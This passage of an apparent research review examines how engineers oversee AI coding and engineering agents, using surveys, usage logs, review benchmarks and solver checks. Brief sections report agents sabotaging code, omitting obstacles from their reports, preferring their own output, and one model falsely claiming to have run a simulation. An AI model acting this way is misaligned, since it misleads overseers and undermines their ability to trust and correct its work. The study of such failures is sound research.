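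Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and randomly sampled 3,100 of the recent ones about code review. A language model labelled the claims in each document from three perspectives (neutral, critical of AI's effect on review, and appreciative of it) and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fit together and arrived at 26 factors and 67 links between them, such as "a higher review load reduces the depth of review".

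Several of these problems reinforce each other. Agents produce more code than reviewers can read, so reviewers skim. Code from agents also tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less careful. Reviewers who skim get less practice at spotting subtle faults and don't come to understand how the program works, so they are less able to review the next change. They also write less code themselves, which weakens the programming skills they need for reviewing. Junior developers may lose the most, because detailed comments from seniors are one of the ways they learn.

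The loop can also run the other way, with reviewers who distrust agents' code reading it more closely, catching more problems and becoming better at reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that the outcome depends on how a team organises its reviews. For example, a team might require careful human review of risky changes and leave routine ones to automatic checks. Practitioners disagree about some of the other links, including whether automated review makes code better or worse.

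A loop like this doesn't necessarily end in collapse. Suppose a heavier workload reduces the depth of review by ten percentage points, and the resulting loss of skill reduces it by another three. If each further drop is three-tenths the size of the one before, the total drop levels off at about 14 points (10/0.7). Depth keeps falling only if each drop is at least as large as the last. The theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't predict whether depth will level off.

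Agarwal and colleagues present their work as a proposal for others to test. Their sample of 3,100 documents covers a wide range of opinion, but these are still opinions rather than measurements. Early adopters and companies that sell review tools write more than most developers, and AI may have written some of the documents. A direct test would follow reviewers for a year or more and regularly measure how many planted defects they find without AI. If the theory is right, those who mostly skim should get worse compared with those who read closely.

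### Civil, structural and mechanical engineering

Interviews with civil engineers have mostly dealt with attitudes to AI. *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, by Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes, draws on interviews, surveys and journals from 17 American civil engineers with up to ten years' experience. Some worked for organisations with their own AI models, while others could not open ChatGPT on a company laptop. One preferred to do tasks without AI because reviewing its output took just as long. That is a sound reason not to delegate, but it may not hold as the tools improve.

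*Engineers and AI* (Volpe, Simmons and Polmear, 2026) reports interviews with 23 early-career engineers, including nine civil and three aerospace engineers but none listed as mechanical engineers. They mostly used AI for low-risk tasks such as drafting emails and searching for information, and avoided using it for safety-critical work. Several worried that other engineers would rely on it too much. People may describe their own habits more favourably than those of others, so observing the engineers at work would be a useful check.

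Structural engineers often use the AI built into software they already have, according to *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption Workforce and Teams*, in which the American council of structural engineers' associations (NCSEA) summarises its research. These features may not provide a plan to approve or a transcript to read. If they don't, the engineer can only set limits beforehand and review the result.

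*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of ACEC, an American association of engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. The licensing officials said that engineers must stay involved throughout the work and understand it well enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, likewise holds engineers accountable for a workflow's objectives, assumptions and intermediate decisions as well as its final output. Neither work measures how often engineers meet these standards.

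Some studies more closely resemble the interviews with software developers. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with ten hardware and seven software engineers in chip design, all heavy users of their company's generative AI tools, about their work and how they make sure it is accurate. In construction, *The Ethical Compass of the Machine* (2025) used 12 interviews about trust, accountability and oversight, but only five were with project managers. The rest were with AI developers and specialists in compliance or ethics.

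In mechanical engineering, the nearest equivalent to Park and colleagues' observations is *DUCTILE* (2026), in which two engineers used an agent for engineering analysis in product development. The paper calls the experiment illustrative, since two people's behaviour is weak evidence about engineers in general. It proposes a larger study that would measure practising engineers' accuracy, speed and confidence in the results when they do similar tasks with and without an agent.

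## What engineers say they trust and what they let agents do

Interviews and observation cover a few dozen engineers at a time. Surveys and the usage records of coding tools cover many thousands, so they are better evidence of how common a habit is. Surveys record how much developers say they trust agents, and usage records show what they allow agents to do. Neither usually shows whether the agents' work was correct.

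### What developers say they trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly survey. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
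| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concludes that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that rise probably comes from a change in the question. In 2025 people answered on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", but in 2026 they could choose a condition, such as "when I can easily verify the output". A developer who reads every line her agent writes could have picked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and that condition in 2026 without changing her mind. Both surveys also asked in similar terms how favourably people viewed AI tools, and the favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%.

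The 2025 figure is confusing too, because people quote it as both 33% and 29%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 3.1% highly trusted the accuracy of AI output and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, about 33% in total. The 29% comes from the announcement, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. The announcement doesn't explain the calculation, but it seems to count only the people who "somewhat" trusted AI and to drop the decimals. That group made up 40.3% in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and 29.6% in 2025.

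The better comparison counts both kinds of trust in both years, and on that count trust fell from 43% to 33%. Distrust rose from 30% to 46% over the same year. Stack Overflow now gives a figure of 31% for 2025, which matches neither version.

Agent use among developers rose even though few of them trusted AI without conditions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using agents at 31% in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Most organisations in the April survey still limited what agents could do on their own, according to Salivio's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026).

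Developers also seem to keep agents away from the riskiest work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, run or repair live systems. This roughly fits well-calibrated trust, since mistakes in live systems are harder to undo and developers can best judge familiar code. Some of the interviewed developers, however, relied on agents most in languages they barely knew.

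In 2026, engineers most often said they trust output they can easily verify. This describes how they work more than what they believe about agents. Whether it is safe depends on what they accept as verification, because tests that an agent wrote from its own code are easy to run but prove little.

In 2025, 20% of survey respondents reported that they had become less confident in their own problem-solving, and 16% found it hard to understand how or why AI-written code worked. A loss of confidence doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill, and someone whose skills have faded may feel as confident as ever.

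Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey choose to take part and are recruited mainly through the company's own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Developers who now ask an AI all their questions are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may understate trust.

Surveys of companies are even less reliable. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) covers firms that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their firm already let some changes reach live systems after only automated checks, or was preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said so. Companies seldom reverse their engineering plans that quickly, so a change in who responded may explain much of the drop. The question also combines firms that already do this with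 firms that only intend to.

### What reviewers ask of AI-written changes

Code reviewers attach conditions too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents didn't reject pull requests just because an AI had written them. They were willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and someone who would maintain the code after the merge.

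Rahman and colleagues distinguish whether a change is correct from whether it is *reviewable*, meaning that it arrives with enough context and evidence for a reviewer to use her time well. Suppose an agent's account-lockout change is correct but touches 40 files and comes with no explanation of whether the five failed logins must be consecutive. The reviewer has to work out the rule, test it herself and find out who will maintain it. They call this extra work "reviewability debt", and it offsets part of the time the developer saved by running the agent.

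Some projects have begun to write such conditions down. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects examined had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

These conditions are sensible, but an agent can meet some of them on its own by keeping a change small, writing a convincing rationale and attaching a page of test results. It is harder for an agent to imitate a contributor who can explain the change when questioned and who is still there in six months. The respondents were also describing their standards in a questionnaire, without the pressure of a queue of other changes to review.

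### What Claude Code users let agents do

The most detailed public records come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from its user.

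The increase in interruptions follows partly from the increase in auto-approval. A person who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with auto-approval on, she has to interrupt the agent. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer attention. An interruption rate of 9% isn't obviously too low, because the median turn lasted only 45 seconds and many turns probably gave no reason to step in.

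Growing trust is not the only possible explanation for the rise in auto-approval. Anthropic notes that Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have just been adjusting the tool to their preferences. Users who never trusted the agent may also have given up early, perhaps after 20 sessions, in which case the figures for users with 750 sessions would leave them out.

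Later records show that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Rules that allowed any command accounted for 5%, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

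The 97% approval rate for the prompts that did appear doesn't by itself show that people were careless. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, ten of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those ten and approve 99%. A reviewer who refused 30 commands at random would approve 97%, probably including all ten harmful ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, researchers have to plant harmful requests and see whether they are approved. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the planted requests.

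The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them and have opinions about them. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, are written in ordinary language, and are easy to change because the agent hasn't built anything yet. The rate doesn't show that people find the errors in plans, since a developer may reject one just because she prefers another library.

The 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions are a share of survey respondents, while the 40% on full auto-approval is a share of sessions, so the two figures don't show that developers fail to act on their own doubts. If two developers each run 40 sessions with auto-approval and eight others each run ten without it, half of all sessions are on auto-approval, though only a fifth of the developers use it. A developer can also let an agent work unattended and check everything afterwards, which would fit the most common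 survey answer.

### Over-reliance or a better use of attention

One reading of these records is that people gradually stop supervising. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes effective oversight difficult and that long use of AI wears down the abilities oversight requires. Companies urge users to check output but give them almost no means of doing so. On this view, a user who approves her five-hundredth prompt without reading it is responding predictably to a badly designed job. This is a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new measurements.

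On the other reading, experienced users have learned where their attention is most useful. They stop approving commands one by one, which is tedious when most are harmless, and spend the time reviewing plans, watching for trouble and checking the finished result. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises the autonomy study this way and reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

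Either kind of user could produce the same records. For example, two engineers might both use auto-approval and interrupt 9% of turns. One runs her agent in an isolated copy of the code with no access to customer data, and interrupts when it starts rewriting a module she hadn't mentioned. The other has given his agent the password to the live database, and interrupts mostly to add things he forgot to ask for. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the agent could damage, why the person interrupted, and how many errors got through.

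The evidence that people are shifting their attention sensibly is strongest at the planning stage, where they often push back. For single commands, over-reliance looks more likely. A rule that allows every Python program covers destructive scripts as well as harmless ones, so it can't reflect a judgement about which commands need review. Skipping the prompts is still reasonable if something else limits the damage, such as an isolated environment or an automatic check, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without permission checks had such a safeguard.

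Both readings may be right about the same developer. She may pay more attention to plans than she used to, but have nothing to replace the check that permission prompts provided.

Usage records will also become harder to interpret. Since Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, a user can let a classifier approve actions without having chosen to. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that a similar check in Cursor, a rival coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. People may take such rare interruptions more seriously or be less prepared for them.

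### Who makes the decisions in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined what people decide, rather than what they approve, in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

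This fits the idea that people concentrate on plans, but the study doesn't measure how carefully users examined the 80% of execution decisions they left to the agent.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce counts as an expert, while a senior programmer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. Experts delegated more, with a typical prompt setting off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. This is a reason not to treat heavy delegation as a sign of poor oversight.

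Sessions whose users had more expertise also ended better. A session met the strictest measure, *verified success*, only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or the user's confirmation.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
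| At least partial success, after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, by users in the same broad occupation group. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. A programming background mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs reached verified success, compared with 29% for everyone else.

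The study doesn't establish that intermediate knowledge is enough to supervise an agent. A session can count as a verified success if the tests pass and the user is pleased, even when the code contains a serious mistake. Experts may be much better than intermediate users at noticing such mistakes, but this measure would barely show the difference. The four experts who missed the label leakage in Ma and colleagues' experiment would probably have said their sessions went well.

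The ratings of expertise and success also rely on some of the same evidence. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and by who corrected whom. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly and the agent keeps correcting the user, the user looks like a novice. This overlap could explain some of the link between expertise and success, and the controls for type of work don't remove it.

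Anthropic checked the model's readings against other evidence. When the model classed a session as creating or changing code, automatic logs confirmed a change in more than 90% of cases. Code changes are easy to confirm this way, but the logs don't record how much a user knows. For the harder ratings, Anthropic compared the model with a stronger one, and the two agreed on most sessions. But two language models can misread a session in the same way, and Anthropic acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to settle whether the ratings are right. It also cannot see whether anyone later used the code.

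### Twice as many changes, no more reversions

If people were approving bad work, one would expect problems after the merge. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems at a software company, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

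The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same month. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused.

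Review did not keep pace:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had also grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on about 39 and left about 11 unreviewed. By April 2026 there were 310 for every earlier 100, and at the new rates people commented on about 65 of them and left about 99 unreviewed. Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but far more code was merged that no one but its author had looked at. Approvals without a comment made up about half of all pull requests throughout. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, while others may have been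 given without reading the code at all.

Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The decline in review seems to come from the volume of work rather than greater trust in AI.

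In open-source AI projects, too, the people who automate most get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a review from a second person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted every contributor equally, so a few very productive people account for it. Among those it classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already got less review than most in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests.

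Despite the thinner review at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people still review well.

A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Undiscovered security holes and bugs that an agent patches in ten minutes therefore don't lead to reversions, and developers have less reason to revert anything as patching takes less effort. He et al. also looked for follow-up patches. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. But many defects take longer than two weeks to appear, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never lead to a reversion or a patch.

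Growing volume can also lower the reversion rate while the number of reversions rises. Reversions per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, and pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8. A team that used to have 20 reversions in 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 in 1,800. Its rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but it would have eight more failures to deal with.

Most importantly, the reversion rate depends on the quality of the code as well as the quality of the review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw and reviewers catch 60, so 40 get through. A year later the agents are better and only 50 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, but reviewers catch just ten. Again 40 get through, so the reversion rate stays flat even though reviewers now catch 20% of flaws instead of 60%. The company may be no worse off for now, but it has lost most of its protection against a bad batch of changes.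 Planting known flaws would reveal the decline, as would tracing serious incidents to the changes that caused them and asking who reviewed each one.

A count of pull requests is also a poor measure of what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release has more than twice as much coding activity behind it as before. Some of the extra code may be of little use, and some may be waiting for people to test it, review it or decide whether to ship it, but the totals don't show how much of each there is. If code is waiting, part of the gap comes from the time oversight takes and is a sign that people are still doing it.

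All of these figures come from software, where tools routinely log every approval. A structural design program could log similar data, such as how often engineers confirm the span and supports an agent has read from a drawing. A high confirmation rate would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate for permission prompts. Reversions would be an even weaker measure, because engineers revise drawings for many reasons unrelated to mistakes and can't easily undo a beam once the contractor has poured the concrete.

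## Tests of tools that help with checking or take it over

When agents produce more than people can review, a tool can help people follow the work, prompt them to think about it, or do some of the checking itself. How much checking an engineer can safely hand over depends on what the tool compares the work with. A dashboard shows the work without comparing it with anything, a review agent relies on its own reading of the code, and a structural solver applies the laws of mechanics.

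### A dashboard for several agents

Microsoft researchers designed *ParallelPilot* after interviewing 14 colleagues who often run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four, typically starting another while they waited for the first. Interviewees often missed agents that had hit an error or stopped to ask a question, and one forgot what they had told an agent in another window. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

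Before the agents start, ParallelPilot identifies which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes an order for them. A dashboard then shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer and summarizes each agent's work, but the developer still has to judge the code.

In the controlled study, 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small projects. They had 20 minutes for six tasks in each, using ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary tools for the other. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

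| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

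The last three differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, developers became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but did not feel much better at fixing the problem. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but it shows an agent that is building the wrong thing as still working.

Some developers felt less familiar with the work. One said "I feel like I'm getting dumber", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions and inspect the code. Two explained that having to check each session themselves had refreshed their memory, because they had to work out what the agent was doing. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant displays that take little effort to read. The developers' impressions come from a 20-minute task, and nobody tested how well they understood the code.

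Nobody had to review the code either. The researchers confirmed that each completed task corresponded to a real change, but they didn't measure how well developers could verify the work. The 63% rise in tasks per minute therefore excludes review, the step that most often delays teams. If each task also needed five minutes of review, and the developer could do nothing else during that time, the gain would shrink to about 20%.

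Part of the benefit may also come from a short video about planning and separating parallel work, which developers watched before they used the dashboard. Six of the eight who used the dashboard first said they applied what they had learned when they went back to ordinary tools. A team could adopt those habits without the dashboard.

People don't always act on warnings. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

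### Questions for a mechanical designer

A tool can also prompt the engineer to check her own thinking. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, tested this with 20 people trained in mechanical engineering. Each had to design a light, strong bracket for a ship's engine using Autodesk's generative design software, which was new to them. The designer enters the loads, the fixed points, the spaces to keep clear and the possible materials, and the software generates about 20 shapes. If she puts a load on the wrong side, the software designs brackets for that load instead of the real one.

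Fifteen of the designers had help from a voice that they took for an AI but that spoke messages typed by a person watching their screen. Five of them heard only questions. Another five heard suggestions to plan and sketch, as well as advice. For the remaining five, generative design experts from Autodesk could help in any way except telling the designers what to do.

The researchers scored each bracket out of 5, with one point each for strength, correct loads, reasonable weight, room for the bolts and overall size. All five designers without help scored 1, and none of their brackets passed the strength analysis. Those with help averaged 3.5. The question-only group took slightly less time than the group without help and had the highest average, 4.0, but groups of five are too small to rank the three kinds of help.

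The useful questions made designers picture the real bracket. One designer had attached the forces to the wrong side and could see that the resulting shapes were weak, but didn't know why. When the voice asked why the software might have produced those shapes, the designer found the mistake. Another remembered that a bracket on a ship must also withstand sideways loads.

Questions could also do harm. One designer had set up the loads correctly but changed them for the worse after the voice asked what would happen if they were wrong. Another became more convinced that a mistaken setting was right when asked to explain it. Two designers in the advice group repeatedly failed to correct their loads even after the voice pointed out the problem.

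The people behind the voice knew the task and its usual mistakes. Software would have to recognise those mistakes before it could ask about them, so the study is better evidence of what well-chosen questions can achieve than of what a current AI tool would do.

### Agents that review code

Yang and colleagues measured how well agents find bugs when reviewing code. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, consists of 1,800 past code changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed. 1,000 changes come from 98 open-source projects, and 800 come from two large private codebases at one company. In about half of the open-source changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the rest, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced it back from the later fix.

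The agent receives the project as it stood at the time, with restricted internet access and no hint that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of the first five matches the known bug. The researchers judged 40 reviews themselves and agreed closely with these votes. They also examined 40 of the bugs and found that 37 were genuine and detectable, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

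On the open-source changes, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs overall, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 is no longer the strongest model, so current agents probably do better.

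Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, by adding 64.2% of the half that people missed to the half they caught. This assumes that people would still catch the same bugs with the agent's comments in front of them, which Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt. The 50% credited to people also comes only from how the researchers built the benchmark, not from measuring how many bugs people detect. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

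The score also does not account for false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, but the score counts only one bug per change. The other findings may be real faults or false alarms, and a developer has to read them to find out.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually looked at the right file. Agents using six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and examined the rest of the file. Running the code can expose errors like these, but the agents did so in only 8% of their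 steps.

Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed source code with tests or settings. They did worse on bug fixes too, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and missed new damage it caused. They did much better when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible there, compared with 46% of the open-source ones, which partly explains why detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private code.

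Adding agents was an expensive way to improve the reviews. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, asking for a more comprehensive list raised detection by 5.3 percentage points at similar cost. Using several agents raised it by an average of 2.8 points and cost 3.7 times as much. Combining reviews from three different models did slightly worse than combining three from the same model. This is less surprising given how often different models make the same mistakes.

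Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can review without a person only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. They recommend careful human review for large and mixed changes, and want people to remain responsible for long-term maintainability, which human reviewers judged better than agents did. A team can automatically measure how large and mixed a change is, and could use those measurements to decide which changes a person should see. It is harder to pick out changes whose bugs take knowledge of the wider project to find, because nobody knows yet what the bugs are.

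### Agents that judge engineering solutions

Agents can also review engineering calculations. In *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), one agent turns a problem into equations and a "Verifier" agent checks them against the original description. After a solver runs the equations, an "Evaluator" agent judges whether the result makes sense. On 53 test problems, including scheduling, planning and control, 51% to 75% of solutions met all the practical requirements, depending on the language model. The models tested were older, so newer ones may well do better.

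An agent like the Verifier rereads the request, so it might notice a misread span that a solver can't detect. It might also repeat the misreading, especially if it runs on the same language model.

Agents are less suitable as judges of their own work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Although the tasks were not engineering, an engineer who asks an agent to choose between its design and a colleague's may also get the worse one.

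Agents' reports can also leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, describes two tests in which the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Suppose an agent designing a foundation can't open the soil report and uses a typical value for the soil's strength instead. If it doesn't say so, the calculation may look complete, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's report has no reason to question it. With an automatic log of the files the agent opened, the reviewer could see that it hadn't read the soil report.

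### Solvers and building codes

Luo and colleagues tested how much difference their solver and code checks make. They gave their 44 design cases to a language model with a single prompt, to one agent with tools, and to a team of five agents, all without automatic repair. In each arrangement, 56.8% of the designs met the programmed code limits. When the team also had to revise its design after each failed check, 98.6% did:

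| Structure | Cases | Passed without repair | Passed with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam on two supports | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Dividing the work among more agents therefore made a difference only once they had to respond to the solver. The final designs also used 5.8% less material on average. Switching to another language model made no detectable difference, but that test covered only five cases.

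About six of the 440 runs with repair failed, all of them on frames. The agents could resize the members but not rearrange them, and the problem was the arrangement. This kind of failure is easy to supervise because the system flags the designs that need the engineer's attention.

The 98.6% pass rate comes from the same checks that guided the repairs. Luo and colleagues tested the solver on ten standard problems, and its errors stayed within 1% to 3% of the reference values. But the code checks cover only programmed rules, such as limits on deflection, stress and slenderness, so they can't detect violations of other rules. The structures were also simple, flat models.

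Luo and colleagues also tried 33 difficult requests, including ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete ones. The system mishandled three, then passed all 33 after the researchers fixed those problems. Passing the same requests again is weak evidence that the system would handle new ones, because the researchers made the fixes in response to these failures.

A solver can also give a wrong answer when an agent chooses an unsuitable method. This happened in a test by Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*. Reliability analysis estimates how likely a structure is to fail when its loads and materials vary. For a slender column that may buckle, the safety margin is

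g = π²EI/L² − F

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, L is the length and F the load. The column fails when g ≤ 0. The probability of failure is the total probability of all combinations of E, I, L and F for which this happens. In the paper's example it is about 1 in 258.

One way to estimate this probability is to generate many random columns and count how many fail. A faster method, called FORM, finds the most likely combination of values at which the structure fails and treats the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations as flat there. It works well if the boundary is nearly flat. One agent chooses the type of method, another writes the code, and a solver rather than a language model calculates the result.

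All 20 test problems ran successfully. The median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when a language model answered directly. One direct answer included a false claim that the model had run a simulation, although it could not run code.

In a problem about a bridge girder, however, the system used FORM where the boundary was strongly curved. The code ran without an error, but it put the probability of failure at roughly 1 in 800, about 19 times lower than the reference value of about 1 in 44. The direct answer was closer. Even after special training, the agent that chose the type of method agreed with the reference choice on only 13 of the 20 problems.

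Jeon and colleagues ask the user to confirm the type of method before the calculation starts. But they want to make such analysis accessible to people without specialist training, who may not know when FORM is unsuitable. The system also offers to refine a FORM result, but the tests didn't include that step. For the girder, running random sampling as well would have been a simple safeguard, since the reference calculation needed only 30,000 samples. A large gap between the two results would alert even a user who didn't know which to believe.

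In mechanical engineering, *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar final check for compressor blades. A fast model trained on data predicts how candidate blades will perform, then detailed simulations of airflow and strength test the selected design. The whole process takes about 30 minutes. In the one test case, a compressor rotor, the simulated airflow, pressure ratio and efficiency agreed well with the design targets. These results come only from simulation, so a manufacturer would still need to test a physical blade.

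Researchers could compare how many planted errors engineers catch with and without the solver's results. This would show whether such checks help engineers supervise or make them too ready to accept the design.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof leaves people the least to check. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. Even at the faster rate, reading the proof's 13 million lines would take about 5,400 hours, or nearly three working years.

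Lean makes that reading unnecessary. An agent may misunderstand an argument, report its progress badly or choose its own draft over a better one, but none of this can make Lean accept an invalid step. Lean also checks every line equally strictly, which no human reviewer could do.

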